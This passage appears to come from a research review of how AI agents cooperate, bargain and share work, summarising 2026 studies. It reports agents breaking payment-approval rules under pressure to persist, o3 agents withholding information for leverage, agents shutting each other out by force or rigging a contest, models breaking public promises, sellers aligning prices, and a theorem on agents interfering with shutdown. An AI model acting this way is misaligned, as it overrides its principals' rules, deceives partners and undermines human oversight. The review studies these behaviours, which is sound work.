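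The models that kept cooperating wrote more about future gains and less about past risks. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model was shown 80 rounds of play, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the training may also have taught the model to cooperate directly.

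An ideal player could ignore any unhelpful part of the record, so longer recall would never force it to cooperate less. These models did not ignore the unhelpful parts, and they cooperated less with longer histories. Recall is only one ability among many, but differences in training cannot explain the decline, because the same model played with both short and long histories.

### Defection without a contract, cooperation with one

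In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what would make self-interested models cooperate. They told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In single-round games, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

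Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms, one at a time. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved before. One version showed only the partner's own recent games, and another also showed the past games of the partner's former partners.

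Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew. A mediator can work like the flexible lawyers in the divorce example and cooperate only if both players delegate, which makes delegating safe. Under contracts, players could agree on payments based on their actions. Suppose a lone defector must pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

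Each model designed a mediator or contract, the group voted on the proposals, and the winning one applied if the players chose to use it. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
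|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can do so only if the chance of another round is high enough, which it was in these experiments. The gaps in the table therefore come from how well the models used each mechanism.

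The models used reputation especially badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives explicitly, while a reputation system requires an agent to work out what a partner's history means. The experiment also gave players no way to agree on which past behaviour deserved punishment, and a reputation system that let them do so might work much better.

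The models designed contracts well. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made cooperating at least as good for a player as free-riding, whatever the other players did. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models usually voted for it.

Selection had opposite effects with and without a mechanism to support cooperation. Without one, GPT-4o lost points by occasionally cooperating and died out, leaving only defectors. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably scored highest and spread. Competition between models can therefore strongly favour cooperation if the rules reward it, although the simulation could select from only six models.

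### Cooperating with a similar player

Some models cooperate even without a contract that changes the payoffs if they are told that the other player is similar to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the same prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of them cooperated every time at 100% similarity, and had already reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

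Kundu and colleagues offer a formula that roughly predicts this. Suppose both players intend to defect and will get 1 each. If one considers switching to cooperation, let b be the probability that the other makes the same switch. Switching is then worth

2b + 0 × (1 − b) = 2b,

which is more than 1 if b is above one half. This is the reasoning that evidential decision theory recommends. GPT-5.4 mini instead tended to treat the other player's choice as something it could not influence, as causal decision theory does, and defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved less consistently. It cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at 100%.

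The six models justified cooperating mainly by their own expected payoff and hardly mentioned the common good. When Kundu and colleagues told five of the nine models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. An opponent could exploit these models by faking a high score.

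Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answers to moral or personality questions, the models obtained about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the scores came from a very difficult exam, on which the models' answers differed widely, almost all cooperation disappeared.

### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

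Real agreements often require one side to do its part first and trust the other to do the same later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a board game. Two players, Red and Blue, each cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for every move. Red's starting chips are almost all red, and Blue's are almost all blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

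On some boards, Red can finish alone but Blue cannot. Suppose Blue needs one red chip. Without help, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red gives Blue the chip, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75. Red has no selfish reason to do this unless Blue commits to handing over 10 of its points at the end. Red then gets 75 and Blue gets 65, so both do better than they would without the deal.

In one version of the game, players could promise to cover each other's later moves but could also break those promises. Wyse and colleagues then let six models negotiate binding contracts before the first move. Some contracts listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program enforced them. Others were written in ordinary language, and another model decided during play whether they covered a move. A third kind transferred points at the end, as in the example. The models performed poorly on the unequal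 boards under ordinary trading. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts can produce more cooperation than trading alone.

### The ability is there, but the tendency is not

In *CoopEval*, the same models that defected in a single round could design a contract that made cooperation worthwhile, recognise a good one and then keep to it. Recent models can therefore still find mutually beneficial outcomes, but they show no tendency to cooperate when defecting would score higher, at least when a prompt tells them to maximise their own points.

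A reminder can sometimes restore cooperation without changing the payoffs. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The reasoning models gave too much weight to immediate gains, but several of them became more likely to return cooperation after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. They could evidently reason about the long run but did not do so until reminded.

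If the ability remains, people who design markets or platforms for AI agents may be able to restore cooperation by changing the rules, without retraining any models. But cooperation under a contract isn't evidence of goodwill, because once a lone defector has to pay 2, even a completely selfish player would cooperate. The experiments also guarantee that every payment takes place. Where nobody can enforce an agreement, or the agreement doesn't cover the situation, partners still depend on an agent's own tendency to cooperate. A contract can also help its parties at the expense of others, as a price cartel does.

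### Did earlier models want to cooperate, or did they misunderstand the game?

Two explanations could account for the difference between GPT-4o and its successors. Earlier models may have had a cooperative tendency that training for reasoning has weakened. Or they may have cooperated because they could not work out that defecting gave a higher payoff, while newer models can.

Li and Shirado's results fit the first reading well. GPT-4o gave generously, paid to punish unfair players, and gave less when others did not reciprocate, which looks like a coherent disposition. The small decline in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation also shows that a model can think at length and still cooperate.

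One way to test the second reading is a game in which cooperating is best for oneself as well as for the other player, so selfish and generous players should both always cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such a game, called the harmony game. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o reasoned that defecting was probably safer because both players had defected in the previous round. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time.

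The same researchers had the models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed opponents, and the newer models were no less cooperative overall. The three older models cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time, and the newer ones between 52% and 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous opponents and 18% with exploitative ones. They differed in the last round against a generous opponent, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected.

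*CoopEval* also suggests that GPT-4o did not fully understand the games. It cooperated most when there was no mechanism, but had the lowest scores under mediation and contracts, where cooperating was in its own interest. A model with a strong tendency to cooperate should have done well under those mechanisms, because they made cooperation safe. GPT-4o also sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

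The clearest case of misunderstanding comes from a small model, Qwen3-8B. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that it always cooperated in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but almost never did when told to reason step by step. In another game, it could accept a share of 100 points or refuse and receive 40. It accepted every offer, even 10 points. Of the twelve models in the study, the only one trained to reason refused almost every offer below 40 and accepted the rest. The payoffs may therefore have had little to do with Qwen3-8B's cooperation when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

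An experiment with newer models shows that misunderstanding does not explain everything. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had groups of six play a game modelled on climate change. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The target is therefore worth reaching only if p is above one half, and contributing helps nobody if p is zero.

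Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. The table shows their average contributions at zero risk, first with the standard prompt and then with a neutrally worded one stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
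| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Neutral wording without a selfish goal changed little. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing once the prompt gave them such a goal, so they could evidently tell that contributing was pointless. Without that goal, they seem to have contributed a fair share out of habit. They also mostly answered correctly when asked whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more at a given positive risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. So a model can understand a game and still cooperate by default, which neither reading allows for.

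Stating a goal also complicates comparisons between generations of models. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, and in a single-round dilemma, following that instruction means defecting. Part of the difference between GPT-4o and the recent models may therefore be that the recent ones follow instructions more faithfully. An experiment that tells models to be selfish cannot show how they would treat a partner if given no goal. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no such instruction, and the reasoning models they tested still contributed less than the ordinary ones.

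The evidence suggests that much of the older models' cooperation came from misunderstanding or habit, but a real tendency to cooperate may also have weakened, particularly in some of OpenAI's models. None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, the newer models in the vending test, so they do not show whether either pattern continues.

In a single game, a model's reason for cooperating makes no difference to its partner. Groups of GPT-4o players earned about five times as much as groups of o1 players, whether they cooperated out of generosity or confusion. Over many games, cooperation that comes from confusion is less dependable. Jung and colleagues found that ordinary models often kept cooperating with opponents who exploited them. In Bin Tareaf's tests, reversing the order of the two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

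## Do stronger models share work, bargain and settle disputes better?

In a social dilemma, a model earns more by defecting. Much everyday cooperation involves no such temptation. Forwarding a document to a colleague takes almost no effort, and two parties who want to trade both gain from a deal. In tests closer to this kind of work, newer models often achieve more together. But some capable models withhold help that would take them almost no effort to give, and strong negotiators tend to take more from weak ones.

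### Free help that doesn't arrive

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Advait Yadav, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested cooperation where agents had nothing to lose by helping. Ten copies of one model worked for an imaginary company over 20 rounds. Between them they held 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always had two open tasks. Each task required four particular pieces and earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could ask for any piece and send copies of their own without penalty. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

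The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so it finishes two tasks every two rounds. Ten agents therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in the whole game. A program that followed this policy averaged 204.

OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. A slow start does not explain o3's result, because it still reached only about a quarter of the optimum when given 30 rounds instead of 20. Across the eight models in the study, general capability barely correlated with performance (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a real trend.

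A low total could mean that agents refused to share, or that they failed to ask for what they needed or to submit finished work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated each side of the exchange separately. In one version, software requested every missing piece for the agents, so they mainly had to respond. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. A model that does well only when the software answers can evidently do the work, but its agents do not reliably give each other what they need. The table shows results for six of the models as a percentage of the optimum.

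| Model | No automation | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1 mini did badly in every version, which suggests that it lacked the ability to do better. The three OpenAI reasoning models did almost perfectly once software answered the requests, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that they had been withholding information.

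The agents' private notes support this conclusion for o3. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Agents had no reason to bargain, and if all ten waited for the others to share first, none would receive anything.

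The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld pieces is weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. Its output also fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, which is odd, because automating requests should not make willing agents less productive. In that version, o3-mini agents answered a smaller share of requests, but they also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, down from 95%. Failing to submit finished work is not withholding, and a flood of automatic requests may have distracted them. The same problem affected o3, which submitted only 43% of its completable tasks when software made the requests. The experiment therefore separates unwillingness from incompetence less cleanly than its design suggests.

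A small bonus for sharing greatly increased some models' output. When agents earned $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output rose by 191%, from 34 tasks to 100, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely, gained 1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 5%, well within the variation between runs. Even with the bonus, o3 completed fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 did without one.

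Spelling out the best policy in the prompt also raised output, by 83% for o3 and 99% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini gained more from clearer instructions than from payment, which suggests that it had partly misunderstood what cooperating required.

### Coding agents that stop getting in each other's way

All eight of those models date from 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests more recent ones and compares several generations of Claude. In one experiment, between 10 and 80 copies of a model had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. Agents proposed changes to the program as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them into the shared version. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much they shared code. The code-sharing score is zero if agents work only on files no other agent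 touches, and close to one if they mostly make small additions to other agents' files.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large teams | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often clashed |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In teams of 80 agents building a game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes by keeping to their own files, and they merged more of their work. But agents showed little improvement in building on each other's code before Sonnet 5. Dividing up the files is a sensible way to avoid conflict if the parts fit together in the end, but none of the teams produced a good game. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

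Working together is easier when agents don't depend on each other's output. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in open-source software while sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. Copies of Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, compared with 41 for Opus 4.8. The Mythos Preview group used about 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per flaw, while independent copies, each assigned a section of code, used about 310,000. Most of this difference arose because the group could search anywhere. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the code that the independent agents had searched, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

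Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice, which causes trouble when they need to make different ones. In one trial of the game-building task, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents competed for a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, they sent it 2.4 million requests in one run, and it accepted 117. Similarity can also make coordination too easy. Three to eight profit-maximising sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny.

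### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can also fail because its members don't pool what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three facts in favour of A, and each also knows a different fact in favour of B. Each agent sees three reasons to choose A and one to choose B, but together they have three reasons for A and four for B. If the facts matter equally, B is the better choice, but the group will choose B only if the agents share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

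Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems with this structure, 400 times per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so discussion among the weaker models generally led to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker models could judge the evidence but failed to combine it when it was split among them.

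Agents that trust each other more readily may pool facts better, but they are easier to deceive. In another test, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 was both harder to fool and better at using a fact that only one member of the group knew, which a general increase in trust or suspicion could not explain.

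### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over the next four hours, agents of every model began to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and interfered with each other's work.

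Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, with all three agents agreeing on how to settle the matter. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out by force or never reached a settlement. In many successful runs, the agents recognised that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to decide.

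In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. A count of final outcomes leaves out that earlier use of force. Anthropic points out that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action more quickly. The agents could undo the damage in this test, but a truce might come too late in a conflict with irreversible consequences.

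Mythos 5 agents sometimes agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win, and the losers accepted the result. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The contest ended the conflict, but the agent that proposed it was also trying to win. The losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions, and those users might have preferred a different settlement.

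Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. Its experiments show that greater capability does not guarantee coordination, but the two may still be related, since Mythos 5 did far better than older models at pooling facts and reaching truces. The experiments also involved only Claude models, mostly interacting with copies of themselves. Agents from different developers might find it harder to understand why the others behave as they do.

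### A larger total and a smaller share

In bargaining, a stronger agent can increase the total gain and also take a larger share of it. The made-up figures below show how much the choice of measure matters when it does both.

| Negotiators | Total gain | First agent | Second agent | Second agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| First is strong, modest growth | 80 | 52 | 28 | 35% |
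| First is strong, large growth | 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |

Judged by the total, replacing the first agent with a stronger one is an improvement in both cases. Judged by the second agent's share, it is a decline in both. But the second agent loses 2 in one case and gains 5 in the other, so only the large growth is a Pareto improvement. In general, if the total rises from S to S′ while the weaker side's share falls from w to w′, the weaker side gains only if

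S′ / S > w / w′.

A side whose share drops from 50% to 40%, for example, is better off only if the total grows by more than a quarter.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. More capable models increased the joint gain but also extracted more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement.

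Measuring exploitation requires a standard of fairness. For dividing items and negotiating treaties, a Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. If the two sides can divide a sum of money any way they like and value money equally, that deal is an even split. For shared projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which each side pays in proportion to how much it benefits. If a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to one side and 40 to the other, they pay 40 and 20. Signs of exploitation were weaker in the shared-project game than in the other two, and the agents' main difficulty there was coordinating when money was scarce.

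The results also depended on how much the agents' interests conflicted. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when competition was intense, greater capability no longer changed results in a consistent direction. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), which studies other negotiation games, likewise concludes that improving models' general capabilities is not enough to ensure fair outcomes.

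### Capability and patience in a supply chain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures the size of the gains separately from how they were divided in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40. The two took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

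Each side also had a patience level, δ, which both sides could see in the prompt. A profit agreed in round n was multiplied by δ^(n−1), so a profit agreed in round three was worth 81% of its face value with δ = 0.9 and 16% with δ = 0.4.

The main experiment paired each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with itself. Liang and Xu grouped the models into three tiers.

| Tier | Rounds to agree | Share of possible gains realised | Share left after counting delay | Contracts that lost one side money |
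|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Middle | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

The flagship models realised more of the possible gains and never accepted a losing contract. They also took longer to agree, which cancelled out their advantage when delay was penalised. Whether delay should be penalised depends on the setting. Liang and Xu treat the figures that include a delay penalty as a stress test, because a round between two models takes seconds.

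Liang and Xu then calculated how much of the variation in results each feature of the experiment explained. Capability accounted for 66% of the explained variation in total gains, but only 8% of that in the buyer's share of those gains. For patience, the figures were 7% and 90%.

These percentages are shares of the explained variation, and all the features together explained only 7% of the variation in total gains and 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Capability therefore accounted for about 5% of all the variation in gains, and patience for about 14% of all the variation in the buyer's share. The calculation also leaves out the contracts that lost one side money, nearly all of which involved a baseline model.

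More importantly, each model in this experiment negotiated with itself, so neither side was stronger and the experiment could not show whether a stronger side takes more of the gains. Liang and Xu tested that separately by pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the gains.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
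| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 got a larger share than GPT-5-mini as the buyer, whichever model was selling, and conceded less as the seller. Mixed pairs realised 96.8% of the possible gains and matched pairs 96.1%, so the stronger model's advantage came almost entirely out of the weaker one's share. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned only $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that stronger agents extract more. Patience had a larger effect, though, with the buyer's share ranging from about 26% when the buyer was much less patient than the seller to about 67% when it was much more patient.

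A stronger model does not always get the better deal against another developer's models. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the gains when selling to the OpenAI and Google flagships, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller. The developer also mattered in Affonso's social dilemmas.

Longer reasoning affected bargaining less than a change of model did. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, the model reached agreement sooner, but neither the total gain nor how it was split changed significantly. Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve bargaining results.

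### Knowing what the other side wants

Negotiators can often increase their combined gain by conceding on different issues. Suppose a buyer and a seller want different delivery dates and payment schedules. Getting its preferred date is worth 10 to the buyer and 2 to the seller, while getting its preferred schedule is worth 2 to the buyer and 10 to the seller. Each gets 6 if they meet halfway on both issues, but 10 if each concedes the issue it cares less about. To find such a trade, each side needs to know what the other values.

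*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that agents can usually state what the other side wants, but this knowledge does not reliably guide their offers. When only one side was informed about the other's preferences, that side often got less in return for its concessions. Having agents present their offers explicitly as exchanges made the offers clearer but no more effective.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test for 13 models, found a similar weakness. Every model captured less of the available gain when its counterpart's behaviour contained useful clues. The leading models' beliefs about their counterparts didn't become more accurate over ten rounds, and some became less accurate.

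The number of deals is a poor measure of bargaining skill, because it makes a model that accepts poor terms look highly cooperative. In the same test, models that reached agreement at least 97% of the time captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, at 99.9%, but the lowest share of the gain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share.

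### Losing without noticing

People may not notice when their AI agents get them a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. In two of the four parallel markets, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large given the median price of $12. On a given sale, any extra money the seller gets comes from the buyer, so better haggling doesn't increase their combined gain. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each, which could increase the total gain if the items went to people who valued them more. Anthropic did not measure how many of these extra deals Haiku users would otherwise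 have made.

After the experiment, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

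## How can one property of an agent weaken another?

In Project Deal, the stronger agents got better prices for their users by leaving less for the people on the other side. An agent can be both good at serving its user and inclined to treat others generously, but when it haggles over a price, a better deal for its user is a worse one for the other side. Because of conflicts like this, an agent can become less cooperative even if separate tests of each cooperative property show no decline.

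At least five kinds of conflict matter for cooperation, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Conflict | Example of a pair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed pulls on one decision | Persistence and willingness to stand down | Demonstrated in language models |
| Loss of credibility | Skill at deception and honesty | Predicted by a simple model, tested only in part |
| Protection that blocks generosity | Wariness and trust | Suggested by comparisons between models |
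| Openness that costs bargaining strength | Candour and success in bargaining | Mostly conjecture |
| Loyalty against impartiality | Serving one client and considering everyone | Mostly conjecture |

### Persistence against standing down

People can safely share systems with an agent only if it stops when a decision belongs to someone else. Suppose an agent stops whenever its willingness to stand down exceeds its persistence in the task, and these have strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, a margin of 0.3. In a more capable successor, willingness has risen to 0.7, which would look like an improvement in a test of willingness alone, but persistence has risen to 0.6, so the margin is only 0.1. If an urgent deadline then adds 0.2 to each agent's persistence, the older agent still stops (0.6 against 0.5) but the newer one carries on (0.7 against 0.8).

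*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, company rules require two people to sign off any payment, but the agent can see that only one has, and nobody else is available to sign. The agent must either stop and report back or break the rule. The models attempted each task with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, they were instructed to see the task through and received up to six automated messages telling them to keep working if they stopped early.

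When the rule appeared only in an internal document, this pressure raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% on average. When the user stated the same rule, violations rose from 4.7% to 8.5%. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 87 of 98 violations that another model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents usually cited the user's goal as their justification.

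The effect varied greatly between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 64.9% of cases without the pressure and 89.7% with it, while GLM 5.3 broke them in only 1.0% of cases with it. At least some models can therefore be persistent and still respect rules.

The experiment demonstrates the conflict but doesn't show that greater capability causes it, because the researchers instructed the models to be more persistent and didn't change the models. Developers do have a reason to make stronger agents more persistent. The researchers note in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI credits a set of prompt reminders, including one to keep going, with a gain of nearly 20% on a coding benchmark.

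Greater ability can also outweigh an unchanged reluctance to interfere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of carrying on to that of shutting down will reliably try to prevent the press. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and interfering lowers the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and interfering is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

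Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. An agent that does mind, and subtracts 3 from the value of interfering, would leave the button alone, because interfering gains it only 2.4. But if a more capable agent could achieve 20 by carrying on, interfering would gain it 6.4, and it would interfere despite the same reluctance. Thorstad argues that such results support predictions of catastrophe only with further assumptions about agents' goals. An agent might, for example, value respect for human preferences enough to accept shutdown.

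### Honest promises that nobody believes

An agent can keep every promise and still lose its partners' trust if it becomes too good at lying. Suppose a partner gets 3 if the agent keeps its promise, 0 if the agent breaks it, and 1 if the partner declines the deal. The partner should accept only if the agent is at least one-third likely to keep its promise.

A quarter of agents are honest, and the rest make promises they intend to break. Partners check each promise and catch some of the false ones. If h is the share of honest agents and d the share of false promises that partners catch, a promise that passes the check is honest with probability

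h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − d)).

With h = 0.25 and d = 0.5, the probability is 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.40, so partners accept. If all the agents become more convincing, including the honest ones, who never use the skill to deceive, and partners catch only a fifth of false promises, the probability falls to 0.25 / 0.85 ≈ 0.29. Partners then decline every deal, even though the honest agents are as honest as before. Partners stop accepting deals once they catch fewer than a third of false promises, so a gradual gain in persuasiveness can end trust abruptly.

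Current language models often break their commitments. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a particular move in a one-round game, then let them choose their move in private. On average, the models broke the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Qwen3-30B broke it least often, in 29.4% of scenarios, while Gemini 3 Flash broke it in 68.2%. With the payoffs above, a partner who knew only Gemini's record would decline, because Gemini kept just under a third of its announcements.

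These rates overstate how often the models betrayed anyone. The researchers had chosen the announcements, and most of the broken ones left the group no worse off. In most cases, the models' written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. When a model could gain at the group's expense by breaking its announcement, it did so 38.4% of the time on average.

Trust does respond to honesty. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played for ten rounds. They announced their moves before each round and rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5 after it. In a public goods game among copies of Claude Opus 4.6, nearly all announcements were false at first, but only 8% were false by the end. Average trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19. Neither experiment tested whether honest agents lose trust when all agents become better liars, so that part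 of the mechanism remains a prediction.

### Wariness that turns away good partners

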